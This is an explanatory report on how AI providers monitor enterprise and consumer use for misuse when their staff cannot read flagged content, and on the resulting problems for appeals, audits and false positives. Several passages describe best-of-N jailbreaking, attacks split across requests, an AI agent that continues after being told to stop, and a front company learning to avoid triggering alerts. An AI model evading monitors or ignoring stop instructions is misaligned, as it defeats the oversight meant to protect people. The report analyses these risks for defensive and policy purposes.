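# Accountability for automated safety decisions no human is permitted to review

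## Account restrictions, human review and the reasons for shutting staff out

Companies that run AI models and messaging platforms monitor them for serious misuse and restrict or close the accounts of people who break the rules. Usually, a program flags suspicious activity and an employee reads it before the company acts. Some companies now omit this review and use automated monitoring on material that their employees cannot open, even after the program flags something. A person or business can therefore lose an account over a conversation that nobody at the company can check. Explaining or correcting such a decision has so far depended on someone who could read the conversation.

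The *provider* is the company that runs the model or platform and can restrict accounts. The *customer* is the organisation or person holding the account, and an *end user* is someone who uses the service through that account or through a product the customer has built on it. If a hospital builds a tool for its nurses on an OpenAI model, OpenAI is the provider, the hospital is the customer and each nurse is an end user. A person with a private ChatGPT subscription is both customer and end user. A *flag* is the monitoring system's finding that some activity may break the rules. A *restriction* is any limit the provider places on an account because of a flag, from a blocked feature to a permanent ban. *Human review* means a person examines the flagged content itself, not just a message about it.

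### The ordinary sequence

OpenAI's treatment of ChatGPT users follows the usual order. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which deals mainly with violence and threats, automated tools first check what users write and do. These include classifiers (models that sort text into categories, such as harmless or dangerous), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of files already known to be illegal. Trained staff then review the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the account's earlier behaviour. They may dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer investigation or find a violation. For a bannable offence, OpenAI disables the account, may ban the same person's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. If conversations point to an imminent and credible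 risk to others, it notifies the police. The account holder can appeal.

OpenAI keeps people in this sequence because automated systems may pick up a signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance". A novelist and a poisoner can ask about the same toxin in the same words, and the rest of the conversation often shows which one is asking.

A ban is the most severe restriction. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* also lists warnings, limits on access and blocks on sharing particular content, and the choice depends partly on the severity of the violation and any earlier violations. OpenAI promises account holders less than the word "appeal" suggests. It "may" notify the person with details and reasons, and "may" reassess the case based on what the person sends in. It does commit to reversing the action if the appeal succeeds.

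More of the sequence runs automatically for organisations that build on OpenAI's models through its API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another. The checks introduced with GPT-5 sort requests by risk. An organisation that repeatedly crosses the high threshold receives errors and a warning email, and it loses access to the model if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days. Customers can attach a *safety identifier*, a stable code for each end user, to their requests so that OpenAI can block one user without blocking the whole organisation. OpenAI runs a parallel scheme for hacking-related requests, described in *Cybersecurity checks*. Under that scheme, OpenAI blocks a single end user after human review and warnings, at least where the customer has not opted out of data retention. OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that the system may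 occasionally flag legitimate security research.

### Why some customers will not accept staff access

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API traffic, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Approved customers can choose *zero data retention* (ZDR), under which the provider does not keep prompts or responses after processing a request. Even under ZDR, OpenAI keeps an uploaded image for human review if an automated scan suggests that it shows child sexual abuse, because the law requires the company to report such material.

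Many of the organisations that want zero data retention (ZDR) hold other people's confidential information. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists financial records, health data, confidential business plans and proprietary research. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, consulted more than 100 companies on the subject, and its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many of them work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. These companies' own reviewers have the training and clearance to open such files, but an AI company's reviewers do not. A disclosure can break those rules however discreet the reader is. In some countries, bank secrecy laws make it an offence to reveal a client's affairs to an outsider, and a trade secret keeps its legal protection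 only while its owner takes reasonable steps to guard it. Each additional firm that holds the data also creates administrative work, because the customer has to notify its own clients and amend contracts.

A court has already considered this worry in a case about legal privilege. Privilege protects confidential communications between client and lawyer made for the purpose of legal advice, and a related American doctrine, work product, protects material prepared for litigation. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive charged with securities fraud, had used Claude to work through possible defences, and the FBI seized the resulting documents. In *United States v. Heppner*, the federal judge Jed Rakoff (2026) held that neither doctrine covered them. One of his grounds was that Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy permitted data collection,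 training and disclosure to government authorities.

Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, accept the outcome because Claude is not a lawyer and no lawyer had told Heppner to use it, but they reject the reasoning about the privacy policy. A law firm that stores privileged files with a cloud company keeps privilege as long as the vendor takes reasonable steps to keep them confidential, and they see no reason to treat an AI service differently. They also cite a magistrate judge in Michigan who, on the day of the Heppner decision, protected a self-represented litigant's ChatGPT exchanges. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group, says Rakoff left open whether a non-public tool or a different privacy policy would have changed the result. Access by a provider's staff may therefore not harm privilege. But a law firm can sign a contract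 that shuts those staff out, so it has little reason to risk a client's case on the question.

### Why providers still want to monitor across sessions

Under the older form of ZDR, automated systems examine each interaction separately, and the provider then discards the content. This can catch an obviously dangerous request but may miss a plan spread over several requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which somebody asks about the weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A security engineer might routinely ask either question, but together they can outline a break-in.

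Other patterns have the same structure. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. It also describes espionage and extortion campaigns that become visible only across many requests. An intruder with stolen credentials looks like the customer until a system compares the new traffic with the old. OpenAI adds the case of an AI agent (a model carrying out a long task with some independence) that keeps acting after someone has told it to stop.

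Anthropic initially responded by requiring 30 days' storage of prompts and outputs for its most capable models from 9 June 2026, even for organisations that had previously had zero data retention (ZDR). Its staff could not read the material by default, but a small group of approved reviewers could do so after a flag. In a risk report quoted by Axios, the company called the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks and predicted that customers would dislike it. OpenAI previewed another approach in August 2026, and Anthropic announced its own alternative in September. Both are based on the observation that someone must store conversations to compare them over time, but the provider's employees do not need to be able to read them.

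The result is *staff-inaccessible monitoring*, an automated process whose inputs the provider's employees cannot read, even after the system flags something. The two products, OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, are for organisations. Ordinary ChatGPT subscribers remain under the procedure that uses human reviewers. Anthropic is introducing its version in phases from autumn 2026 and meanwhile offers Claude Fable 5.2 to commercial customers under its standard retention policies.

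### Who may read the flagged content

People use "no human review" for three arrangements that leave very different people able to catch a mistake.

In the first, which can be called *signal-only decisions*, the provider's staff may decide whether to restrict an account, but they see only a *safety signal*, the limited message that the monitoring system sends out about a flag. In OpenAI's design, the signal consists of a category and a severity. The customer receives the full alert, can investigate it in its own records and can choose to send OpenAI relevant material to support an appeal. Unless it does, an OpenAI employee deciding on a restriction cannot compare the signal with the conversation that triggered it.

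Under *customer-side review*, the customer's own staff may read the flagged content and the provider's may not. Anthropic's design follows this approach, sending flags directly to the customer, whose staff then handle them. Anthropic acknowledges that human reviewers remain useful because they can tell real misuse from a false alarm, and many of its customers wanted those reviewers to be their own staff. Customer-side review suits cases of stolen credentials or a single rogue employee, but it is weaker when the organisation itself is suspected, because the reviewer then works for the suspect. Anthropic did not explain in its announcement when it would restrict a customer that looked at a flag and did nothing.

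The strictest arrangement is *user-only content*, which nobody except the user may read. End-to-end encrypted messaging is the familiar example, although the user's correspondents can also read the messages. Only the devices at either end hold the keys, so neither the platform nor anybody in between can open a message. If an automated check on such a service flags a conversation, no human may review the decision except the people who wrote or received the messages. With signal-only decisions and customer-side review, the bar applies only to the provider's employees.

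A single product can mix these features. OpenAI's customers can read their own alerts, much as Anthropic's can, but the two companies differ in who acts on them. End users may also be worse off than customers. A patient who uses a hospital's chatbot benefits from the hospital's right to read the alert only if the hospital takes up the patient's case.

Some restrictions on the provider's staff are firmer than others. Stored content may be encrypted with a *customer-managed key*, which the customer holds. Nobody can read the content without that key, and OpenAI's staff have no copy of it. In other cases, the restriction depends more on the terms of service. In a mode called Private Retention, OpenAI keeps encrypted content on infrastructure it manages and excludes that content from human review unless the law requires otherwise. OpenAI also reserves the right to move particular customers, after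 written notice, to a mode called Safety Retention if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read what the classifiers flag.

### Four demands

For someone who has lost an account, accountability means getting reasons for the decision, a chance to contest it, an outside audit of the system that made it, and a remedy if it was wrong. OpenAI's published consumer procedure makes some provision for reasons, appeal and reversal, but does not mention outside audit.

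Reasons have to identify both the rule and the conduct that broke it. A category and a severity roughly indicate the rule but don't describe the conduct. Customers may also receive too little information. For example, OpenAI has a related type of alert, which warns that an AI agent may have unintentionally moved, accessed or destroyed data. The alert includes a field for the reason, but OpenAI leaves it empty for zero-data-retention requests.

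Excluding staff most directly undermines the account holder's chance to contest a decision, which is worth little unless someone can weigh their evidence against the data the monitoring system used. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues that encryption and attestation (a hardware-signed statement of which software is running) can support strong safeguards without routine human access, but names appeals among the challenges such designs face.

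In an outside audit, someone independent of both the provider and the customer checks how often the system's flags are wrong and whom the errors affect, which no single appeal can reveal. The auditor can find the system sound on average while an innocent customer remains locked out.

A remedy means restored access and, where the loss was serious, perhaps compensation. Nobody has to read a conversation to restore an account, so shutting staff out should affect this demand less than the others. But providers have not always built a way to restore access. OpenAI warns developers that, once it has blocked a safety identifier, it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier".

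### The virology laboratory

Suppose a virology laboratory uses a provider's model through an API, under zero data retention, to analyse viral sequences and plan experiments. The laboratory is the customer and its researchers are the end users. The monitoring system raises a flag, and the provider's staff receive only the safety signal "biological, high severity". The provider restricts the account, and every researcher's requests begin to return errors.

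Several explanations fit those three words. A researcher may have asked routine questions about how a virus enters human cells, using terms that a weapons programme would also use. A doctoral student may have gone well beyond the approved project. Or an outsider may have stolen the laboratory's access key and used it for something the laboratory would want stopped. The provider's staff cannot tell which of these happened. The laboratory can search its own records, guided by a fuller alert if the arrangement provides one, but it is also the party under suspicion.

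The case is invented, but its parts resemble current practice. OpenAI's developer documentation provides for blocking end users whose biological or chemical activity looks risky, and it directs life-science customers who need fewer limits to a special access programme. When OpenAI's systems repeatedly block clearly benign or authorised requests, its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* asks the user to send the exact safety message, the time, the request ID if available and a brief, redacted task description, and to leave out proprietary data. If the laboratory's provider worked in the same way, the employee handling the complaint would have three words from the monitoring system and a redacted summary from the suspect, but no conversation to check either against.

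## How monitoring works when provider staff cannot read the content

In the laboratory's case, software read the researchers' requests, kept some of them, compared them and discarded nearly everything except the label "biological, high severity". Providers differ in where they store the text they keep, who can decrypt it and who receives the finding. Those choices largely determine who could later discover that the software was wrong.

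### From a conversation to a safety signal

Encryption protects a conversation in storage and in transit, but monitoring software has to decrypt the text before a classifier can analyse it. The provider's software can therefore process conversations that its staff are barred from reading. Under zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI promises that its personnel will not review customer content. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, advice for buyers from the consultancy Convective, interprets that promise literally, as covering people but not the automated systems that still process the text.

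The first check can run while the conversation is still in the computer's memory. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic has used since June. After each of Claude's responses, the software adds a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude records whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it concerns, how urgently a human should review it and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation. Because the model has just processed the conversation, the assessment requires only a few more words of output and no stored copy.

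A check like this covers only one conversation. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, says in a Chinese trade-press report, CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), that software cannot detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information from earlier.

The provider also chooses how much of the finding leaves the system. A one-sentence explanation would help anyone who had to check a flag, but if it named the virus and the experiment, it would disclose the laboratory's unpublished project to an outside company. OpenAI's staff receive only a category and a severity, which disclose almost nothing about the project but also give the staff almost nothing to check.

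### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026. According to Convective, OpenAI began rolling it out to API customers in phases on 22 September. Convective also summarises OpenAI's implementation guide for developers, which gives more detail than the preview.

When a safety classifier refers an interaction for further analysis or a sampling policy selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft, set to expire after 30 days. The customer must not set its storage to delete the records sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to each record's location, but no copy. If the customer has turned on customer-managed keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt the record. Automated systems can then analyse related interactions together.

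A customer checking a flag cannot assume that a stored record was considered suspicious, because the system also samples ordinary traffic. The store also holds only part of the history. If the classifier referred two of a researcher's questions and sampling missed the forty around them, the laboratory would need its own logs to show that the forty concerned a vaccine. Stored records expire after 30 days, so a customer who starts late may have lost them. Convective does not explain whether the customer can open a record with its own key or also needs OpenAI's. If both keys are needed, the customer's storage could hold evidence that the customer cannot open alone.

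OpenAI also offers a hosted mode, Private Retention, which stores content on OpenAI's own infrastructure. In the August preview, it described a version in which the customer controls the encryption keys. Customers do not always choose this mode, because OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for ZDR for specific customers after written notice. It then keeps their content in encrypted logs. Customers who want ZDR with Private Safety Processing must set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements.

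Outsiders' access to the text also depends on who holds it. In the copyright case brought by the *New York Times*, OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats. The LessWrong essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* uses this example to explain the appeal of systems that the host cannot read. If customers keep the records in their own storage, a court would normally have to get them from the customer.

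OpenAI says the safety signal "can be used to determine whether enforcement is necessary". In the preview, the company did not explain whether an employee or a program decides this, how many levels of severity there are, or which restriction each level leads to. It also did not describe what the customer's full alert contains. The laboratory could investigate properly if the alert identified the requests behind the flag, but it would have to search through months of records if the alert added only a date and a longer category name.

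OpenAI wants to catch people who coordinate across accounts, but it has not said whether "related interactions" can include requests from different customers. If the system linked requests from two customers, each customer could presumably read only its own requests, and neither set might look suspicious alone. Even a cooperative customer with perfect records could then be unable to reconstruct the finding.

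The preview mentioned appeals but did not specify who would hear them, how soon they had to be answered, or whether a restriction would stay in force in the meantime.

OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September that might have answered some of these questions. At the time of the preview, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that the technical detail was not yet public, though the implementation guide has since supplied part of it. Convective, writing on 30 September, relies on that guide and does not mention a white paper. November press reports on OpenAI's related products do not mention one either, so it is unclear whether OpenAI published it.

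Gogia considers the architecture entirely feasible because security teams have worked from derived indicators for a generation. He told CBINEWS that the difficult part is verification. He says OpenAI wants the vendor to hold the alert and the customer to hold the case, and that under ZDR the burden of investigation remains but shifts to the customer. He adds that Private Safety Processing detects abuse but does not give a business a forensic record, and that OpenAI has never claimed it does. A customer that expects to have to defend itself must build that record separately.

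### Private Inference

Private Safety Processing governs what happens to stored content. But while a model is generating an answer, the prompt must also be in a computer's memory, where someone with enough control over the machine could in principle copy it. OpenAI did not mention any hardware protection against this in its August preview. Its newer product, Private Inference, addresses that gap.

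Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 25 November 2026 that a small group of customers had begun testing private inference. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prompts and responses stay encrypted while the model processes them on specially isolated hardware, and that outsiders can verify the hardware's security. The isolated area is a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), which shields its contents from the machine's operator, and the verification relies on attestation. OpenAI's engineers should then be unable to read a query even while the model is processing it.

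OpenAI's Private Intelligence package consists of Private Inference and ZDR with Private Safety Processing, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026). OpenAI introduced the package at its developer conference on 29 September and advertises it on its business pages for "sensitive business work". Private Inference is in alpha, an early test version, and interested companies can register through a form. OpenAI has published no price and, as Faisal notes, no date for general release. The company is still adding the specialised computing capacity that a wider launch would need.

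Private Inference is meant to prevent employees from viewing a conversation during processing, even in an emergency when they might previously have done so by breaking a policy or obtaining special permission. This does not make the flag more informative for a wrongly restricted customer. The reports on the alpha do not describe how a flag would leave the isolated hardware or whether it would contain more than the usual two fields. Tetali also lists incidents and software updates among the open challenges of such designs. An update could complicate an appeal because the version of the monitor that raised the flag may no longer be running when the customer disputes it.

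OpenAI plans to extend the approach beyond businesses. A job advertisement for its Private Computing team describes work on private inference and storage for ChatGPT, the API and future consumer devices, intended to keep users' data private "even from OpenAI". If the same monitoring reached an ordinary subscriber's account, the subscriber would have to deal with alerts without the security staff, logs and lawyers that a bank has.

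### Anthropic and the dispute over 30-day retention

Anthropic began from the opposite position with its June 2026 data retention rule, which covered Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5 and later models of similar ability. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for hacking and biology. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains the rule as a conservative choice for models whose new abilities can be used for both harmless and malicious purposes.

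The change affected only organisations with a zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement, because Anthropic already kept everyone else's conversations for safety purposes. A company using Anthropic's own platform could switch on retention in one workspace, use the new models there and keep ZDR in its others. Customers who reached Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud kept the retained data in their existing cloud environment. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless a safety investigation or a legal duty required it to keep the data longer.

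Under this rule, a small group of Anthropic's reviewers could read a flagged conversation. Many regulated businesses objected to this access, but it also gave customers some protection. Someone at Anthropic with power over the account could read the text, see that the apparent attacker was a security engineer doing routine work, and dismiss the flag.

The dispute that followed was partly commercial. When OpenAI previewed its alternative, it noted that some recent deployments had required customers to let their provider retain sensitive content, a description that fitted Anthropic. The two companies also disagreed about how much of the original text the provider needs access to once it has a signal. Anthropic made a stronger case for storing data than for storing it for a particular length of time. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in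 your cloud* points out that the company argued for keeping data for a "meaningful period" but never showed that detection requires 30 days.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September 2026. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on 25 November that EFS had launched in public beta.

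Activity data can sit in the customer's own account at Amazon, Microsoft or Google, under the customer's encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic, so old activity drops out of the analysis as new activity arrives. They look for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs that somebody has stolen or leaked a customer's credentials. Munish Kumar Sharma, the security chief at Wells Fargo, says in a statement that Anthropic published that the bank keeps custody of the data and Anthropic operates the detection.

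The resulting flags go to the customer. In the laboratory's case, a biosafety officer could open the flagged exchange before any request failed, recognise an approved experiment and close the matter. If a doctoral student had strayed from the approved project, the officer could deal with the student without cutting off everyone else. This is much better than three words sent to a stranger, if the laboratory has such an officer and the officer has time. Help Net Security tells security managers that staffing the alert queue is now their job. The companies that helped design EFS included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Such organisations already employ people to watch for insider misconduct, but a ten-person laboratory probably does not.

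Anthropic lets customers turn on customer storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review separately, so a customer could apparently keep the logs in its own cloud and still let Anthropic's reviewers look at flags. That combination might be safer than the fully automated one for an organisation with no reviewers of its own. Anthropic promises that EFS requires no human review by its employees, which is weaker than promising that they can never review anything.

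Eight members of an association of large financial firms helped Anthropic define "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look", but Anthropic did not include those conditions in its announcement. It also did not disclose the length of the rolling window, which Help Net Security observes determines what an attacker could hide by spacing requests out. The length matters to innocent customers too, because a customer that does not know how far back the system checked cannot know which of its records might explain the flag.

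### Whether Anthropic can still restrict an EFS customer

Anthropic's announcement does not cover suspensions or appeals under EFS. Its standard commercial terms, which predate the product, allow it to suspend a customer it reasonably believes is breaking its usage rules, and the announcement does not waive that power. Although customers may own the logs, Anthropic runs the model and can stop answering their requests. If a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, that company can also close the account.

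Anthropic says that none of the EFS options changes how the model behaves, so milder limits should still apply, including Claude's refusals of dangerous requests and the additional safeguards on Fable models. A researcher may therefore have a request blocked even when no flag has been sent to anyone.

It is harder to establish what Anthropic would know when it suspended a customer. Anthropic says that flags go "directly" to customers, which could mean that it receives nothing. In that case, an EFS flag alone could not lead Anthropic to act, and it would need other evidence to suspend a customer, such as a series of blocked requests, a tip from the police or a complaint from a victim. The description could also fit a system in which Anthropic's software counts the flags or records their severity without showing anyone the content. Anthropic would then be making signal-only decisions much like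 OpenAI's.

Whether Anthropic receives a count of flags matters most when the customer is the wrongdoer. If Anthropic receives nothing, a front company set up to develop malware could read its own alerts, learn which behaviour triggers them and avoid it. If Anthropic receives a count, it can act against the front company, but it can also suspend an honest laboratory that investigated five flags and correctly dismissed them all. Anthropic has not explained whether customers must report their findings or whether it would accept their conclusions.

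### Microsoft's modified abuse monitoring

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, where it acts as the provider and runs its own monitoring. Its arrangement for preventing staff from reading content, called modified abuse monitoring, is older and simpler than the two new products. OpenAI has a control with the same name on its own API.

Under Microsoft's ordinary procedure as of 2025, classifiers check prompts and responses for harmful content, and other software looks for patterns of repeated abuse. A language model then reviews a sample of the flagged material. If the model's confidence is too low, an authorised employee may read the text. Once Microsoft has confirmed enough abuse, it emails the customer. The customer usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before Microsoft suspends access, except in severe or recurring cases.

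Customers who handle sensitive material can apply to Microsoft for modified abuse monitoring. If Microsoft approves, it stops storing their prompts and responses for this purpose, so its employees have nothing to review. Automated checks can still run on each request as it is processed. Customers can still offer an explanation, but employees can no longer check it against the conversation.

Even with this storage switched off, some Azure features keep data at the customer's request, such as uploaded files, saved conversations and stored responses. Microsoft keeps this data in the customer's own Azure tenancy, encrypts it and, for most features, offers a customer-managed key as an additional layer. A customer that uses these features may have a good record of what its staff asked. Other customers depend on their own logging, because Microsoft's arrangement, unlike Private Safety Processing,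 does not place flagged records in the customer's storage. Customers therefore avoid holding a new collection of sensitive text, but nobody has a copy of a flagged exchange unless the customer saved one.

### Private Processing in WhatsApp

Unlike the arrangements described so far, WhatsApp's AI features have no organisation between the provider and the person using them. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, announced Private Processing in April 2025. It is designed to let people use AI on their messages, for example to summarise an unread group chat, without giving Meta or WhatsApp access to those messages.

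The phone first obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that a request comes from a genuine copy of WhatsApp without identifying the account. It then uses attestation to check which software is running in Meta's trusted execution environment (TEE), and encrypts the request so that only this software can open it. The request travels through a relay operated by another company, which hides the phone's internet address from Meta. The model writes the summary inside the TEE and sends it back encrypted, and the system does not keep the messages.

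This design leaves no one at the provider to review content and no customer's security team to take over. Users also have few ways to judge an automated check that runs inside the trusted execution environment (TEE). The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that such systems offer real privacy but weaker guarantees than end-to-end encryption, because users still have to trust the hardware maker, the network operators and the abuse monitoring.

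The anonymous credential would also make it difficult for Meta to close an account because of a flag raised inside the TEE, since Meta does not learn which account sent the request. A check there can block the task, but a ban would require another way to link the request to a person. WhatsApp does ban accounts, mainly because of their sending patterns and reports from other users, and lets banned users request a review in the app. OpenAI and Anthropic cannot easily offer the same anonymity, because they want to trace misuse to a customer across many sessions. Any company that adds such tracing to a private consumer service would also make it possible to punish users for content that nobody else can read.

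### The arrangements compared

"Not disclosed" in the table means that the company has not explained the point in its main public account of the product.

| Arrangement | Where content is stored | Who holds the keys | What the provider's staff receive | Who decides on a restriction | Appeal route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ZDR with Private Safety Processing (phased introduction since September 2026) | Customer's Amazon or Microsoft storage, for 30 days | With customer-managed keys on, OpenAI's key alone is not enough | Category and severity; the customer receives the full alert | OpenAI; whether a person or a program is not disclosed | Customer may send OpenAI information; procedure not disclosed |
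| OpenAI: Private Retention | OpenAI-managed infrastructure, encrypted | Customer, in the hosted version previewed in August 2026 | Category and severity | OpenAI, as above | As above |
| OpenAI: Private Inference (alpha since November 2026) | Protects content during processing; storage depends on the arrangement used with it | Hardware shields content from OpenAI during processing | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
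| Anthropic: 30-day retention (since June 2026) | Anthropic, or the customer's cloud environment on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud | Customer-managed keys optional for eligible organisations | Flagged conversations, for approved reviewers | Anthropic | Not set out in the retention rules; reviewers can reread the content while it is stored |
| Anthropic: EFS (public beta since November 2026) | Customer's own cloud account, if chosen | Customer, if chosen | Flags go to the customer; whether Anthropic receives any signal is not disclosed | Customer handles the flag; Anthropic keeps a contractual power to suspend | Not disclosed |
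| Microsoft: modified abuse monitoring | No storage for abuse monitoring | Not applicable; customer-managed keys available for most features that store data | Results of automated checks, without stored content | Microsoft | Customer can usually explain or fix the problem after an email notice |
| WhatsApp: Private Processing | None after the request is complete | Only the user's phone and the TEE can open the request | No message content and no account identity | The system can refuse a task; WhatsApp bans accounts on other evidence | Request for review of a ban in the app |

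## How often automated flags are wrong and what human review corrects

Even without reading the laboratory's conversations, its provider can ask how often such flags are right. That depends partly on the quality of the detector, but it can depend even more on how rare the misuse is, because a tiny error rate still produces many mistaken flags across a very large number of innocent people.

### The arithmetic of rare misuse

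A hypothetical provider has 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to abusers. Its detector flags 99% of the abusers' accounts and 0.1% of the innocent ones, which is its *false-positive rate*. It therefore produces 99 correct flags and about 1,000 wrong ones. Its *precision*, the share of flags that are correct, is 99 out of roughly 1,099, or 9%. The provider could truthfully advertise the detector as 99.9% accurate, even though about ten of every eleven account holders it flagged would be innocent.

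If an employee then reads every flagged conversation, clears 90% of the wrong flags and confirms 95% of the right ones, about 100 wrong flags and 94 right ones remain, so precision rises to about 48%. The reviewer spares 900 innocent account holders and lets five abusers go. But the reviewer also has to read the conversations of 1,000 innocent people, which is what a bank or a hospital wants to prevent.

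These numbers are illustrative, but the calculation is general. Let *p* be the share of accounts that are abusive, *r* the share of abusive accounts the detector catches, and *f* the false-positive rate. Then:

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If a reviewer confirms a share *c* of the correct flags and lets through a share *w* of the wrong ones, the formula becomes:

precision after review = *prc* / (*prc* + (1 − *p*)*fw*)

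Human review raises precision, the share of approved flags that are correct, only if the reviewer approves a larger share of correct flags than of wrong ones. If an employee sees only the safety signal and approves nine flags in ten regardless of merit, precision stays at 9%. Knowing the severity level helps the reviewer a little if mild flags are wrong more often than severe ones.

Precision depends heavily on how common abuse is and on the false-positive rate. If 10,000 of the million accounts were abusive, the same detector would have a precision of 91%. If only 100 were abusive but the false-positive rate fell to 0.01%, precision would be about 50%. A detector that works well against spam, which is common, can therefore perform badly against weapons development, which is rare. The provider can require stronger evidence before the system flags an account, but the system will then usually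 miss more abusers.

An average false-positive rate also doesn't show which customers are wrongly flagged most often. Suppose 500 of the innocent accounts belong to virology laboratories, and the detector wrongly flags a fifth of them for using the ordinary vocabulary of their field. Those 100 flags hardly affect the overall rate, but each laboratory is 200 times as likely to be wrongly flagged as the average innocent customer.

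Heavy users face a similar problem when the provider checks each conversation separately. Even at a false-positive rate of 0.01% per conversation, someone who has 1,000 conversations has almost a 10% chance of at least one wrong flag, assuming the mistakes are independent.

### Published counts of bans, appeals and reversals

Calculating a real provider's precision requires knowing which flagged accounts were innocent, and companies seldom publish that. Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many appeals it receives and how many bans it overturns. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), those Anthropic gave for the previous half-year, and those in its *Platform Security* (2025). The percentages are calculated from the rounded counts.

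| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals | Overturned, as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and the share of appeals that succeeded tripled. Anthropic published no explanation with the figures. Its detectors may have made more mistakes, its appeals staff may have become more lenient, or it may have banned large numbers of accounts for a reason that is easy to get wrong. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists creating an account from an unsupported location and breaking the terms of service as grounds separate from misuse, so the ban total includes people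 who signed up from the wrong country as well as people accused of writing malware.

OpenAI is harder to assess because its *Trust & transparency* page gives no worldwide count of bans, appeals or reversals. The page does count government requests for data and reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for suspected child abuse material. OpenAI made 126,597 of those reports in the first half of 2026. It files European figures separately under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, but it is hard to work out from them how many people were locked out. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company records warnings as suspensions, and that one piece of content can produce several recorded actions.

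The DSA has produced much larger numbers for social media and other platforms. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally since the law took effect. *DSA appeals*, a blog analysis of the largest platforms' reports, gives a rate of 39.1% for the second half of 2025, or 17.7 million full or partial reversals among 45.3 million decided complaints. TikTok, Meta and Google account for most of that total. Google received another 17.8 million complaints about Google Search but did not disclose the outcomes. Both rates cover deleted posts and reduced visibility as well as closed accounts, so they are a poor guide to how often an AI company wrongly bans a business.

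### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose the invented provider bans all 1,099 flagged accounts without review. Fifty innocent people appeal, and the provider restores ten of their accounts. It can then report that it reversed 20% of appeals and fewer than 1% of bans, even though 91% of its bans were wrong.

The reported rates are far off because most people never appeal. Innocent people have more reason to appeal than guilty ones, which pushes the reversal rate among appeals above the true error rate among all bans. A fraudster with hundreds of disposable accounts, for example, may not bother to defend any of them. But many innocent people give up, miss the notice or open another account, and their bans are never counted as mistakes. If Anthropic wrongly banned only the people it later reinstated, its latest figures imply 42,000 mistakes in six months. If it wrongly banned people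 who didn't appeal as often as those who did, it made about 1.2 million. The published counts don't show which estimate is closer.

The person deciding the appeal can also be wrong, either by upholding a mistaken decision or by reversing a correct one. And a provider may restore an account even though the original decision was reasonable, for example because the owner has since proved that a hacker was using it.

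Some reversals do not involve a judgement about the content. Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin body that settles disputes between users and social media platforms, received 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026 and decided more than 10,000, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) describes "a large number of default decisions", in which the Centre ruled for the user because the platform did not supply the content. These rulings do not establish whether the user broke a rule.

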